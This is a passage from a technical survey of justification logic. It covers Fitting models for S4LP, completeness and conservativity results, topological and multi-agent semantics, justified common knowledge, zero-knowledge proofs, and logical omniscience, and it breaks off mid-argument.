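A Fitting model for S4LP has a set W of worlds, a reflexive and transitive accessibility relation R, a valuation for atomic statements, and an evidence function 𝓔. For each term t and formula F, 𝓔(t, F) is the set of worlds at which t is admissible evidence for F. The evidence function must satisfy five conditions:

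- Constants: if the constant specification contains c:A, then 𝓔(c, A) = W.
- Application: 𝓔(s, F → G) ∩ 𝓔(t, F) ⊆ 𝓔(s·t, G).
- Sum: 𝓔(s, F) ∪ 𝓔(t, F) ⊆ 𝓔(s + t, F).
- Proof checker: 𝓔(t, F) ⊆ 𝓔(!t, t:F).
- Monotonicity: if w is in 𝓔(t, F) and wRv, then v is in 𝓔(t, F).

The clause for □ is Hintikka's, and the clause for terms adds evidence to it:

t:F is true at w if and only if □F is true at w and w is in 𝓔(t, F).

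The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares admissible evidence to evidence that a court admits, which the jury should consider but which may prove nothing. So t:F can be false at a world either because the agent does not implicitly know F, or because she does but t has no bearing on F.

These conditions make the axioms of LP true at every world. The proof checker axiom, t:F → !t:(t:F), depends on two of them and on the transitivity of R. Suppose t:F is true at w. The proof checker condition makes !t admissible evidence for t:F at w. Monotonicity makes t admissible evidence for F at every world v accessible from w. By transitivity, every world accessible from v is also accessible from w, so F is true there. Therefore t:F is true at every such v, and !t:(t:F) is true at w.

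The connection axiom, t:F → □F, needs none of the five conditions. It holds because □F is one of the two requirements in the truth clause for t:F, so it would remain valid under any evidence function. The models therefore give the axiom no independent support. Someone who thinks that a person can have a good reason for F without ruling out every situation in which F is false would reject the truth clause as well as the axiom.

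### A fact without a reason

Take a model with one world, accessible from itself, at which the atomic statement p is true. In its evidence function, each constant is evidence only for the axioms it justifies, compound terms are evidence only for what the conditions on application, sum and the proof checker require, and variables are evidence for nothing.

In this model □p is true, because p is true at the only accessible world. But t:p is false for every term t:

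1. If t is evidence for F in this model, then t:F is a theorem of S4LP. This holds for constants, since c:A is a theorem whenever c justifies A. The axioms for ·, + and ! carry it over to compound terms.
2. If t:F is a theorem, then so is F, by factivity.
3. The atomic statement p is not a theorem, because it is false in other models.
4. So no term is evidence for p.

The formula □p → t:p is therefore false in this model for every t, even though the agent has a reason for every theorem of S4LP.

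With only one world, the agent implicitly knows every truth, which is far more than anyone knows, but adding a second world avoids this. Let p be "it is not snowing", and suppose the traveller in the windowless room considers two worlds possible, one with rain and one without, and no snow in either. Each world is accessible from itself and from the other. With the same evidence function at both worlds, the traveller implicitly knows p but has no reason for it, and does not know whether it is raining.

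She can also have some reasons and lack others. The variable x can stand for last night's forecast. If we make x admissible evidence for p at both worlds and add whatever the five conditions then require, x:p is true, and so is (a·x):(p ∨ q), where a justifies p → p ∨ q. Terms without x are evidence for exactly what they were before, so none of them justifies p. If she also hears dripping, which is admissible evidence y for rain, y does not justify the claim that it is raining, because she cannot rule out the world without rain.

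### Why evidence has to be monotone

Let world w have access to itself and to world v, and let v have access only to itself. Let p be true at both worlds, and let x be admissible evidence for p at w but not at v.

- □p is true at w, and x is admissible evidence for p there, so x:p is true at w.
- x:p is false at v, because x is not admissible evidence for p there.
- Since v is accessible from w, □x:p is false at w.

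The principle t:F → □t:F therefore fails at w, although the connection axiom still holds there. The structure violates monotonicity, so it is not a Fitting model, and the failure is consistent with the principle being a theorem of S4LP. In the historian example, x is her photograph of Lincoln, and v is a situation where the photograph is a forgery but Lincoln was nonetheless tall, which monotonicity rules out.

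The structure also shows that the proof checker depends on monotonicity. Even if !x is admissible evidence for x:p at w, !x:(x:p) is false at w because x:p is false at v.

Monotonicity allows evidence that is missing at one world to appear at a world accessible from it. The structure is therefore still a Fitting model if x is admissible evidence for p only at v. Then ¬x:p is true at w but □¬x:p is false there, so the model refutes ¬t:F → □¬t:F, the extra axiom of S4LPN. The sleeping witness fits this model if w is the world where he slept and v is the world where he watched the train leave.

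The extra axiom holds if admissible evidence is the same at w and v and t is admissible evidence for F only where □F is true. S4LPN therefore requires admissible evidence to be conclusive. Under these conditions, if t:F is false at a world, then t is not admissible evidence for F there or at any accessible world, so t:F is false at those worlds too. The first condition alone is not enough, because if t is admissible evidence for F at both w and v and F is false only at w, then t:F is false at w and true at v.

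### Completeness

S4LP is sound and complete for Fitting models, meaning that a formula is a theorem of S4LP if and only if it is true at every world of every Fitting model. Fitting cites his 2004 report on LPS4 as the source of the completeness proof.

The proof uses a single large "canonical" model, whose worlds are all the maximal consistent sets of S4LP formulas.

1. World Δ is accessible from world Γ if Δ contains every formula G for which Γ contains □G. The axioms □F → F and □F → □□F make this relation reflexive and transitive.
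2. An atomic statement is true at Γ if it belongs to Γ, and t is admissible evidence for F at Γ if t:F belongs to Γ.
3. The evidence function satisfies all five conditions. For monotonicity, suppose t:F is in Γ and Δ is accessible from Γ. Then □t:F is in Γ, because t:F → □t:F is a theorem, so t:F is in Δ.
4. A formula is true at Γ exactly when it belongs to Γ. The proof is by induction on the length of formulas.

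In step 4, the case of t:F depends on the connection axiom. If t:F is in Γ, then so is □F by that axiom, so F belongs to every accessible world and is true there by the induction hypothesis. Since t is also admissible evidence for F at Γ, t:F is true at Γ. Conversely, if t:F is true at Γ, then t is admissible evidence for F there, so t:F is in Γ.

If □F is not in Γ, there must be an accessible world without F. The set containing ¬F and every G for which □G is in Γ is consistent. If it were inconsistent, finitely many of these G, say G₁, …, Gₙ, would imply F. By necessitation and closure, □F would then follow from □G₁, …, □Gₙ, so □F would be in Γ, contrary to assumption. Any maximal consistent set that extends this set is therefore an accessible world without F.

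The completeness proof for S4LP requires these additional worlds, but a single maximal consistent set is enough for LP because LP has no formulas □F.

If F is not a theorem, some maximal consistent set contains ¬F, and F is false at the world which that set forms in the canonical model. The same construction works for S4LPN, whose extra axiom makes evidence the same at linked worlds. The evidence in a canonical model is always conclusive. *Introducing justification into epistemic logic* includes completeness theorems for both systems.

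### No new laws about □ alone or terms alone

Fitting notes in *S4LP and Local Realizability* (2008) that S4LP is conservative over both S4 and LP. A formula without terms is a theorem of S4LP only if S4 proves it, and a formula without □ is a theorem only if LP proves it. Each half can be proved by choosing a suitable evidence function. The connection axiom t:F → □F therefore yields no new theorems in the language of either logic, although an axiom that connects two logics can do so.

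Suppose that F contains no terms and is not a theorem of S4. Then F is false at some world of an ordinary model with a reflexive and transitive relation. This becomes a Fitting model if we make every term admissible evidence for every formula at every world, because all five conditions then hold automatically. The truth values of formulas without terms do not change, so F is still false at the same world and is not a theorem of S4LP.

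In a model of this kind, t:G is true exactly when □G is, for every t and G. It describes an absurd agent for whom any reason justifies everything she implicitly knows. The model thus removes the semantic distinction between t:G and □G, much as the forgetful projection removes the distinction in formulas by replacing each t: with □.

For LP, suppose that F contains no □ and LP does not prove it. Then F is false in some one-world model of LP. The evidence function of this model covers only formulas without □, so we have to extend it:

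1. For any formula G of S4LP, let G⁻ be the result of erasing every □ from G. In the new model, let t be evidence for G exactly if t was evidence for G⁻ in the old one.
2. Erasing the boxes turns □G → G and □G → □□G into G⁻ → G⁻. It turns closure into (G⁻ → H⁻) → (G⁻ → H⁻), and the connection axiom into t:G⁻ → G⁻, which is factivity. Axioms of LP remain axioms of LP.
3. Count every tautology as an axiom, as Fitting does, and let every constant justify every axiom. Then the condition on constants holds for the axioms of S4LP, because it held for the erased versions.
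4. The conditions on application, sum and the proof checker also hold, because erasing boxes does not disturb conditionals or terms. Monotonicity is trivial with one world.
5. F contains no □, so it is still false.

All the new theorems of S4LP therefore contain both □ and a term. Because S4LP is conservative over S4, any procedure that decides S4LP also decides S4. So S4LP is harder to decide than LP, unless Π₂ᵖ and PSPACE are equal.

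### Models in which everything known has a reason

Fitting calls a model fully explanatory if, whenever □F is true at a world, t:F is true there for some term t. In such a model, the agent has a reason for everything it implicitly knows. The models in which the traveller has no reason for p are not fully explanatory.

No term t makes the schema □F → t:F valid, even over fully explanatory models. Given t, choose a variable y that does not occur in it. Take one world at which p is true. Let every term that contains y be evidence for every formula, and let all other terms be evidence only for what the constants generate. The model is fully explanatory, because y justifies every truth. But t does not contain y, so it is not evidence for p, and □p → t:p is false.

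The reason for p can thus be a different term in each model, with no single term that works in all of them. In the same way, everyone has a mother, but no one is everyone's mother.

S4LP has no quantifiers over terms, so only infinite sets of formulas can distinguish fully explanatory models from the rest. The set containing □p and ¬t:p for every term t is true in the one-world model with no reason for p, but false in every fully explanatory model. Any finite part of it is true in some fully explanatory model, because a variable y that does not occur in its terms can serve as the reason for p. A logic can therefore be complete for fully explanatory models without proving □F → t:F.

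LP is complete for fully explanatory models when every axiom has a constant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this completeness is in a suitable sense equivalent to internalization, and fully explanatory models also lead to a second proof of the realization theorem. In 2008, Fitting called it an open question whether S4LP is also complete for fully explanatory models, and he settled the question under an extra condition on constants.

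The condition requires that if a constant justifies an axiom, it also justifies the formula obtained by replacing every term that contains a certain variable with □. For example, a constant for the sum axiom y:p → (y + x):p must also justify y:p → □p, in which □ replaces y + x. Fitting adds two schemas, both already theorems, to the axioms so that the replacement always turns axioms into axioms: t:(F → G) → (□F → □G) and □(F → G) → (u:F → □G). His condition rules out constant specifications in which each constant justifies only one axiom.

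Under this condition, replacing all terms that contain x with □ turns any theorem into another theorem. This yields a new rule. If x:F → G is a theorem and x does not occur in F or G, then □F → G is also a theorem. Fitting observes that □ behaves like an existential quantifier. In first-order logic, if G follows from "x has property P" for an arbitrary x, then G follows from "something has property P". The connection axiom resembles the companion law that "t has property P" implies "something has property P".

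To build fully explanatory models, Fitting starts with a finite consistent set of formulas and adds □F → x:F, where x is a variable that has not yet appeared. The enlarged set remains consistent, because if it led to a contradiction, replacing x with □ would turn the added formula into the tautology □F → □F, and the original set would already have been contradictory. Repeating this for every formula F, each time with a new variable, gives every implicitly known statement a reason. Logicians do the same in first-order logic when they introduce a new name for an object that has property P if anything does. They use the name for convenience and do not conclude that a particular object must have P.

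The theorems of S4LP therefore hold both in models that meet Fitting's condition, where everything true in all open situations has a reason, and in the model of the traveller, where something true in all open situations has none.

### Stricter standards for explicit knowledge

The models so far use one accessibility relation for both □F and t:F. A variant gives explicit knowledge its own relation, Rₑ, which is reflexive and transitive and contains R. Then t:F is true at w if t is admissible evidence for F at w and F is true at every v such that wRₑv. Evidence must be monotone along Rₑ.

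The connection axiom remains valid. Every world accessible from w by R is also accessible by Rₑ, so if F is true at all worlds accessible by Rₑ, it is true at all those accessible by R. However, □F and admissible evidence for F are no longer enough for t:F. Suppose the traveller ignores the possibility that the forecaster lied when she forms everyday opinions, but has to consider it when she is asked for proof. A world where he lied and snow is falling is accessible by Rₑ but not by R. She implicitly knows that it is not snowing, and the forecast is admissible evidence for this claim but does not justify it.

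The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that separate relations become necessary when the two notions obey different laws, for instance S5 for implicit knowledge and LP for explicit knowledge. But a single relation is technically enough for that pair, because R is an equivalence relation in the canonical model for S5 and LP with the connection axiom, and the rest of the completeness proof does not change. The reason to add a second relation is to represent different standards of knowledge or the reasons of more than one person. For a single agent, S4LP is sound and complete with respect to both models with one relation and models with two, so the two kinds of model validate the same formulas.

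### Tests on the real line

The topological reading of S4 is older than possible-worlds semantics. In the late 1930s Alfred Tarski, Marshall Stone and Tsao-Chen Tang noticed that the axioms of S4 match the laws of the interior operation, which removes the boundary points from a set. A formula stands for the set of points at which it is true, and □F stands for the interior of F's set. McKinsey and Tarski later proved that the formulas valid on the real line under this reading are exactly the theorems of S4.

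Artemov and Nogina add a test function M. For each term t and formula F, M(t, F) is the region of possible outcomes of test t for F. Their three systems without operations on tests, S4B0, S4B1 and S4B2, correspond to different truth conditions:

- In S4B0, t:F is true at the points of M(t, F) where F is true.
- In S4B1, t:F is true at the points of M(t, F) that lie in the interior of F.
- In S4B2, the condition is the same as in S4B1, but M(t, F) must be open, which means that it contains none of its boundary points.

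Let the points be the possible values of some quantity, and let F mean that the value lies in [0, 1], the interval from 0 to 1 including both ends. Let the test region be (−1, ½), which excludes its ends. Then □F is true on (0, 1). With the condition of S4B1 or S4B2, t:F is true on (0, ½), the overlap of (0, 1) and (−1, ½).

At ¾, □F is true because the value is strictly between 0 and 1, but t:F is false because the value is outside the test region. At −¼, the point is in the test region, but F is false, so the test does not confirm F. At 0, F is true but □F is false, because there are negative values arbitrarily close to 0.

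The conditions differ at the edges. The table compares them, with a closed test region for S4B1 to bring out the effect of openness:

| System | Test region | Where t:F is true | t:F → □F | t:F → □t:F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4B0 | (−1, ½) | [0, ½) | fails at 0 | fails at 0 |
| S4B1 | [¼, ½] | [¼, ½] | holds | fails at ¼ and ½ |
| S4B2 | (−1, ½) | (0, ½) | holds | holds |

With the closed region, the test confirms F at ¼ but not at slightly smaller values. The agent can then have a reason without being in a position to know that she has it. Open test regions remove these borderline cases.

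Any possible-worlds model with a reflexive and transitive relation becomes a topological space if a set of worlds counts as open when it contains every world accessible from any of its members. The interior of F is then the set of worlds where □F is true, and a test region is open exactly when the evidence is monotone. In the model with a forged photograph at v, the region {w} is not open because v is accessible from w but lies outside the region.

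On the real line, the extra axiom of S4LPN, ¬t:F → □¬t:F, can hold at every point only if the test confirms F everywhere or nowhere. If both introspection principles held, the set where t:F is true and the set where it is false would both be open, and the real line cannot be divided into two non-empty open sets. In the example for S4B2, the axiom fails at ½, where the test does not confirm F but does so at slightly smaller values. S4LPN, in which an agent always knows whether her reason is good, is therefore a poor model of someone reading a continuous measurement.

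Artemov and Nogina prove that S4B0, S4B1 and S4B2 are complete for topological models, including those on the real line and on higher-dimensional Euclidean spaces. They start from a finite possible-worlds model in which a given formula is false, and map the interval (0, 1) onto its worlds with a continuous function that takes open sets to open sets. Each point in the interval gets the truth values of the world it maps to, and the test regions transfer in the same way. The theorem does not cover the operations ·, + and ! on tests, which Artemov and Nogina left to later work.

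### Evidence functions and awareness functions

The truth clause for t:F has the same form as the definition of explicit belief in the logic of general awareness. Both require □F and also require F to be on a list of formulas. At each world, the evidence function gives every term its own list, which contains the formulas for which that term is admissible evidence. Artemov later took such lists as the meaning of terms in his "modular models".

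The list of formulas for which a single term is admissible evidence can be as irregular as an awareness set. A term t may be admissible evidence for A ∧ B but not for A. However, if t justifies A ∧ B and c justifies the axiom A ∧ B → A, then c·t justifies A. The conditions on the evidence function connect the lists of different terms in this way, and the length of a term reflects how many steps separate one statement from another.

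These connections also limit how far the models can separate implicit from explicit knowledge. If every axiom of logic has a constant, then by the lifting lemma the statements that have some reason at a world are closed under logical consequence, as the implicitly known statements are. The traveller can implicitly know that it is not snowing without having a reason for it, because she has no reason for anything that implies it.

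The pupil who knows the axioms of geometry is harder to model. Her reasons for the axioms combine into a term t for the theorem F about triangles, so t:F is true in the model even if she has never found the proof. To represent her ignorance, the model must limit the terms available to her, for instance by using Fitting's bound on their complexity.

In 2013 Igor Sedlár developed the comparison with awareness into a different reading of LP. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treated LP as a multi-agent modal logic in which the justification terms are agents, or more exactly the actions of agents. A natural way to understand s·t on this reading is as a joint action that draws one inference from a conditional supplied by s and its antecedent supplied by t.

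## Several agents who share justifications, 2004 to 2022

S4LP describes one person and her reasons. But a proof on a blackboard is a reason for everyone in the room, and each person in the room also knows that the others can read it. Artemov built logics for this situation in a 2004 technical report and a 2006 article on "justified common knowledge". Each of n agents has an implicit operator Kᵢ, which obeys the laws of T, S4 or S5. The justification terms obey LP, and all the agents share them. The connection axiom now has one version for each agent:

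t:F → KᵢF

If the agents obey S4, the system is called S4ₙLP. With a single agent it is S4LP.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the models. Each agent i has her own accessibility relation Rᵢ, and a further relation R, which is reflexive and transitive, belongs to the justifications. As in the one-agent models with two relations, KᵢF depends on the worlds accessible by Rᵢ, and t:F depends on admissible evidence and the worlds accessible by R. One condition links the relations:

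Rᵢ ⊆ R, for every agent i

This condition makes the connection axiom valid for every agent, just as it does for one.

A model with one agent can do without a separate relation for justifications, but a model with several agents usually needs one, because the agents leave different situations open. Suppose a friend of the traveller in the windowless room is standing outside and feels raindrops. He has ruled out the dry world, but the traveller has not. Since R contains both of their relations, it still leaves the dry world open, so the raindrops are not a shared justification for "it is raining". A statement can have a shared justification only if it is true in every situation that any of the agents leaves open.

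It has to exclude more than that, because R is transitive. If agent 1 considers v possible at w, and agent 2 would consider u possible at v, then w reaches u by R. So F must also be true at u, even if both agents have ruled u out at w.

### Knowledge about other people's knowledge

The axioms lead to the same result. The proof checker and the connection axiom together show that a shared reason for F gives agent 1 knowledge of what agent 2 knows:

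1. t:F → K₁(t:F), by the proof checker and the connection axiom for agent 1, as in S4LP.
2. K₁(t:F) → K₁K₂F, from the connection axiom for agent 2 by necessitation and closure.
3. t:F → K₁K₂F, from lines 1 and 2.

The argument extends to any depth. Line 1 has a counterpart t:F → Kᵢ(t:F) for every agent i. If t:F → X is a theorem, then so is Kᵢ(t:F) → KᵢX, and therefore t:F → KᵢX. We can start with X = KⱼF and add operators one at a time, so t:F implies K₁K₂F, K₂K₁K₂F and every longer formula of this kind. This holds even if the agents obey only T, because the proof checker gives us t:F → Kᵢ(t:F) without positive introspection.

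### Justified common knowledge

Artemov obtained a purely modal logic from these systems by replacing every "t:" with a single new operator, J, and leaving the operators Kᵢ alone. For example, K₂(F ∨ s:G) → t:K₁H becomes K₂(F ∨ JG) → JK₁H. The result is a logic in which J obeys S4 and satisfies

JF → KᵢF

for every agent i. JF means that F is common knowledge on the strength of some proof or other evidence that everyone accepts. The formula no longer names the evidence, but Artemov gave an algorithm that recovers it. Given a derivation with J, the algorithm finds terms for every J, while each Kᵢ stays implicit.

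The computer scientist John McCarthy had already arrived at the same logic in a 1978 report with three colleagues, which added an imaginary agent called "any fool" and assumed that everyone knows whatever this agent knows. *Forms of Generic Common Knowledge* (Antonakos 2013), a dissertation that Artemov supervised, proved that McCarthy's three systems match Artemov's for agents who obey T, S4 and S5, provided that J also obeys S5 in the S5 case. McCarthy's fool is the least informed member of the group, whereas J stands for a source that everybody trusts.

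### Two kinds of common knowledge

Game theorists and computer scientists usually mean something else by common knowledge. Let EF mean that everyone knows F. Then F is common knowledge, written CF, if F is true, everyone knows F, everyone knows that everyone knows F, and so on without end. Two axioms capture this without an infinite formula:

- CF → E(CF)
- F ∧ C(F → EF) → CF

The second is called the induction axiom. It means that if F is true, and it is common knowledge that everyone knows F whenever F is true, then F is common knowledge.

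In a model, CF is true at w if F is true at every world that w reaches by a chain of steps along the agents' relations. The relation for J must contain all these chains and may contain other links. JF is therefore at least as demanding as CF, and in a logic with both operators JF → CF is a theorem:

1. JF → E(JF), because JF implies JJF, and JJF implies Kᵢ(JF) for every agent.
2. C(JF → E(JF)), by necessitation for C.
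3. JF → C(JF), by the induction axiom applied to JF.
4. JF → CF, because JF implies F.

The converse fails in a model given by Antonakos, which has two worlds, a and b, with p true only at a. At each world, both agents consider only that world possible, but the relation for J also links a to b, so at a, Cp is true and Jp is false. For example, two neighbours watching the rain together can each see that the other sees it, so it is common knowledge in the usual sense that it is raining. But they may accept a stricter standard for shared evidence, such as their insurer's, by which a dry day remains possible until somebody produces a record.

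The same model shows that J does not satisfy the induction axiom. The formula p → Ep is true at both worlds, because everyone knows p at a and p is false at b. Since p is also true at a, p ∧ J(p → Ep) is true there, but Jp is false.

Logicians often define common knowledge by an equation in which the unknown X appears on both sides:

X ↔ E(F ∧ X)

Both CF and JF solve the equation. JF implies that everyone knows F and that everyone knows JF. Conversely, E(F ∧ JF) implies JF because agents know only truths. CF is the weakest solution, since it is true wherever any other solution is true. JF can be any solution that fits the S4 laws for J. The equation alone is not enough to define a notion of common knowledge, because a contradiction also solves it. Nobody can know a contradiction, so both sides are false.

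Artemov has argued that public announcements produce more than CF. Truthfully announcing an atomic fact eliminates every world where the fact is false, including worlds that no chain of the agents' steps could reach, so the fact is then true throughout the model. Antonakos calls this universal knowledge, the case of J in which every world reaches every other.

### When J can replace C

In *Justified and Common Knowledge* (2007), Antonakos showed that for many purposes the choice between J and C makes no difference. Let G, F and H be formulas without C. Then

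G ∧ CF → H

is a theorem of the logic with C exactly when G ∧ JF → H is a theorem of the logic with J. So if common knowledge appears only among the assumptions, J leads to the same conclusions as C.

If G ∧ JF → H is a theorem, then so is G ∧ CF → H, because C satisfies all the axioms for J. For the converse, suppose that G ∧ JF → H is not a theorem. Then some model has a world w where G and JF are true and H is false. We can replace the relation for J with the smaller relation for C. This does not affect G, F or H, which contain neither operator. F was true at every world reachable from w by the larger relation, so it is true at every world reachable by the smaller one. CF is therefore true at w, and G ∧ CF → H is false there.

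In the dissertation, Antonakos extends the argument to every formula in which C occurs only negatively, in the sense used for normal realizations. This condition is close to the best possible, because the induction axiom has only one positive occurrence of C and fails for J.

J has practical advantages over C when either will do. Logicians can eliminate the cut rule from derivations with J, but have no satisfactory finite method for doing so with C. Artemov's algorithm for finding terms starts from derivations without cuts, which is why it works for J. Other logicians had designed justification terms for C by 2013, but none had proved a realization theorem for them. Some experts also conjecture that deciding whether a formula is a theorem is easier with J. For C and at least two S4 agents, this problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the length of the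 formula.

### The muddy children

Antonakos tests J on a well-known puzzle. Two children, Ann and Ben, both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. A parent tells them that at least one of them is muddy, and asks each whether they know if they are muddy. Both answer at the same time that they do not. Ann can now work out that she is muddy.

Let A mean that Ann is muddy and B that Ben is, and let K₁ and K₂ be their implicit knowledge operators. Both children knew A ∨ B before the parent spoke, because each could see a muddy forehead. But Ann did not know that Ben knew it. She could not see her own forehead, and if it were clean, Ben would see no mud. The parent's statement adds K₁K₂(A ∨ B), which follows from a shared justification for A ∨ B.

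Antonakos derives Ann's conclusion with J. With the terms of S4₂LP in place of J, the derivation also records which evidence she uses. It has three premises:

- d:(A ∨ B), where d is the parent's statement.
- e:(K₂A ∨ K₂¬A), where e is the sight of the two children facing each other.
- f:¬K₂B, where f is Ben's answer.

By internalization, there are terms a, b and c for the three theorems that the derivation needs.

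1. (a·d):(¬A → B), where a justifies A ∨ B → (¬A → B).
2. (b·!(a·d)):(¬K₂B → ¬K₂¬A), where b justifies (a·d):(¬A → B) → (¬K₂B → ¬K₂¬A).
3. ((b·!(a·d))·f):¬K₂¬A, from line 2 and Ben's answer.
4. ((c·e)·((b·!(a·d))·f)):A, where c justifies (K₂A ∨ K₂¬A) → (¬K₂¬A → A).
5. K₁A, by the connection axiom.

The theorem in line 2 depends on the connection axiom for Ben. If he shares a reason for ¬A → B, then he knows ¬A → B. So if he had seen that Ann was clean, he would have known that he was muddy. His answer shows that he did not know this, so he must have seen mud on Ann.

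The proof checker appears in line 2 because Ann relies on what Ben could infer from the parent's statement. She therefore needs a reason to think that the statement is available to him, not just that it is true. If the parent had whispered it to each child separately, she would have no such reason.

Line 4 gives a shared reason for A, so Ben knows that Ann knows she is muddy, Ann knows that he knows this, and so on. The premises omit Ann's answer, ¬K₁A. It would contradict line 5, because the logic has no tenses and cannot distinguish what Ann knew when she answered from what she knows a moment later.

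The conclusion K₁A does not contain C, and neither do the answers to most puzzles of this kind. Antonakos's theorem therefore explains why J is enough to solve them.

### Proving as an act

In the puzzle, evidence arrives because somebody says something, but S4ₙLP has no formulas about such acts. Justification stit logic adds them. "Stit" stands for "seeing to it that", the phrase on which Nuel Belnap and colleagues based their logic of action. Olkhovikov (2017), in *A completeness result for implicit justification stit logic*, pictures a group of researchers who write their proofs on a whiteboard that nobody ever wipes. The logic has four modalities: "j proves A by t", "j proves A", "A has been proven by t" and "A has been proven". The last is true if some proof of A is on the board whatever anyone does next. It therefore expresses that A has a justification, which no formula of S4LP can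 express. For j to prove A, j's present choice must guarantee that some proof of A appears, and there must be no particular proof of A that would have appeared whatever the agents chose. Which proof appears can depend on the other agents' choices, so j can prove A without being certain to prove it by any particular t. Both "j proves A" and t:A imply that A is known. Olkhovikov axiomatized the two modalities that do not mention t, and *Explicit justification stit logic* (2017) covers the two that do.

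### Private reasons

In S4ₙLP, t:F → Kᵢ(t:F) is a theorem for every agent i, so no agent can have a secret reason. Representing secret reasons requires terms that belong to individual agents. Yavorskaya introduced logics with such terms in 2006, writing t:ᵢF for "t justifies F for agent i". One of these logics has an operation for checking another agent's reasons. If t justifies F for agent 1, agent 2 can use it to obtain a justification for t:₁F.

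Antonakos combined private terms with shared ones. Writing [t]F for a shared justification, the combined system has the axiom [t]F → t:ᵢF for every agent i. It has no implicit operators, but every theorem about J and Kᵢ has a realization in it. For instance, J¬F → K₂¬K₁F means that if it is justified common knowledge that F is false, then agent 2 knows that agent 1 does not know F. Its realization is

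[x]¬F → (g·x):₂¬(y:₁F)

where g is a shared justification of ¬F → ¬(y:₁F). From the public refutation x of F, agent 2 constructs a private reason to conclude that y does not justify F for agent 1.

### Convincing someone without showing the proof

People sometimes want to prove that they know something without revealing how they know it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced protocols for this in 1985. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power answers challenges from a verifier whose computing time is limited.

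A common illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. The verifier is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover has to say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the verifier has an excellent reason to believe that she can see a difference, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

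The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the outcome of such a protocol with two formulas. Let Kₚ be the prover's implicit operator, let t:ₚF mean that t is her justification for F, and let s:ᵥG mean that s is the verifier's justification for G. If s is the term that the protocol produces, then

- s:ᵥKₚF
- ¬s:ᵥ(t:ₚF), for every term t

After the protocol, the verifier has a reason s to believe that the prover knows F, but he does not learn her justification t for F. He therefore has explicit knowledge of her implicit knowledge. He also has a reason for F itself, because Kₚ is factive. If c justifies KₚF → F for him, then (c·s):ᵥF.

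In a model with two worlds, the verifier can know that the prover knows F without knowing her reason. Let F mean that the balls differ in colour, and let F be true at both worlds. At the first world, the prover's evidence is x, seeing a red ball on the left and a green one on the right. At the second, it is y, seeing the same balls the other way round. The prover can tell the worlds apart, but the verifier cannot. KₚF is true at both worlds, so he knows that she knows F. But x:ₚF is true only at the first world and y:ₚF only at the second, so he does not implicitly know either, and by the connection axiom he can have no justification for either. He does implicitly know (x + y):ₚF, but from this he can conclude only that her reason is x or y.

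The two formulas simplify the logic from which they come. A cheating prover can be lucky, so real protocols offer high probability and not certainty. Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer (2021), in *A logic of interactive proofs*, therefore add probabilities to a logic with an implicit operator and private terms for each agent, joined by the connection axiom. The journal version appeared in 2022. A term f(n, t) stands for the verifier's view of a run in which the prover relies on t and the challenge has difficulty n. The prover's behaviour depends on t, but the verifier need not have access to it. For every exponent k there is a threshold beyond which all n satisfy three conditions:

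- If t:ₚF is true, then f(n, t):ᵥKₚF has a probability of at least 1 − 1/nᵏ.
- If t:ₚF is false, then f(n, t):ᵥKₚF has a probability of at most 1/nᵏ.
- If t:ₚF is true, then f(n, t):ᵥ(t:ₚF) has a probability of at most 1/nᵏ.

The first two conditions make the protocol convincing, and the third keeps the prover's reason private. If k = 2 and n = 1000, and 1000 is above the threshold, an honest prover has a probability of at most one in a million of failing to convince the verifier, and the same bound applies to the probability that her secret leaks. Lehnherr and colleagues also allow runs of infinite difficulty, for which the probabilities are infinitely close to 1 or 0. They proved that the axioms are sound for their models and conjecture that the axioms are also complete.

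They call the third condition "evidentially zero-knowledge". It is weaker than the cryptographic definition of zero-knowledge, which requires that a machine without the secret could produce transcripts indistinguishable from those of real runs, so that the verifier learns only that the claim is true. The logic cannot express this requirement because it cannot compare terms. A protocol that revealed half of a password would fail the cryptographic definition but could still satisfy the third condition if the verifier could not work out the rest.

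## Attempts to turn implicit knowledge back into explicit knowledge, 2006 to 2014

The connection axiom, t:F → □F, drops the term t, and between 2006 and 2014 logicians studied how to get a term back. Artemov and Roman Kuznets measured how much computation it takes to find a proof of F, given a statement that someone knows F. Fitting, Kuznets and Meghdad Ghari worked on realization, which replaces each □ in a theorem with a term. One problem was whether this is possible for every theorem of S4LP, since those theorems may already contain terms.

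### Tests for logical omniscience

Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, use chess and noughts and crosses to criticize awareness sets and similar filters. Anyone who knows the rules of either game has implicit knowledge of whether the first player has a strategy that never loses. An ordinary adult can learn such a strategy for noughts and crosses and see why it works, but chess requires a much larger search. An awareness set either contains a formula or doesn't, so it doesn't capture this difference in size. A correctly written chess program is aware of all the rules and can apply each of them, and it fails to find the strategy only because it runs out of time or memory.

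Artemov and Kuznets therefore look at the cost of getting from a knowledge assertion, such as □F or t:F, to a proof of F. They proposed one test in 2006, and Artemov and Kuznets, in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (2009), added a stronger one:

- Weak test: whenever a knowledge assertion about F is a theorem, F has a proof whose size is at most polynomial in the size of the assertion.
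- Strong test: an algorithm can find a proof of F from the assertion in polynomial time.

A polynomial bound, such as n² or n³ for an assertion with n symbols, is the usual standard of feasible computation. An agent whose logic fails a test is logically omniscient in the corresponding sense. A logic that passes the strong test also passes the weak one, because an algorithm can't write out a very long proof in a short time.

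The tests allow any kind of proof, as long as a program can compute in polynomial time which theorem a proof establishes. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow introduced this general notion of a proof system in 1974. A logic that fails a test under this notion would still fail with a different set of rules. The measure of size has to be reasonable, since every logic would pass the weak test if each proof counted as having size 1.

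### Why □F fails

The formula □F is only one symbol longer than F, however hard F is to prove. Artemov and Kuznets turn this observation into an argument that S4 fails the weak test:

1. Suppose that S4 passes with □F as the knowledge assertion. Since □F is a theorem whenever F is, every theorem F has a proof of size polynomial in the size of F.
2. A machine could then recognize theorems by guessing a proof and checking it. This would put the problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check quickly.
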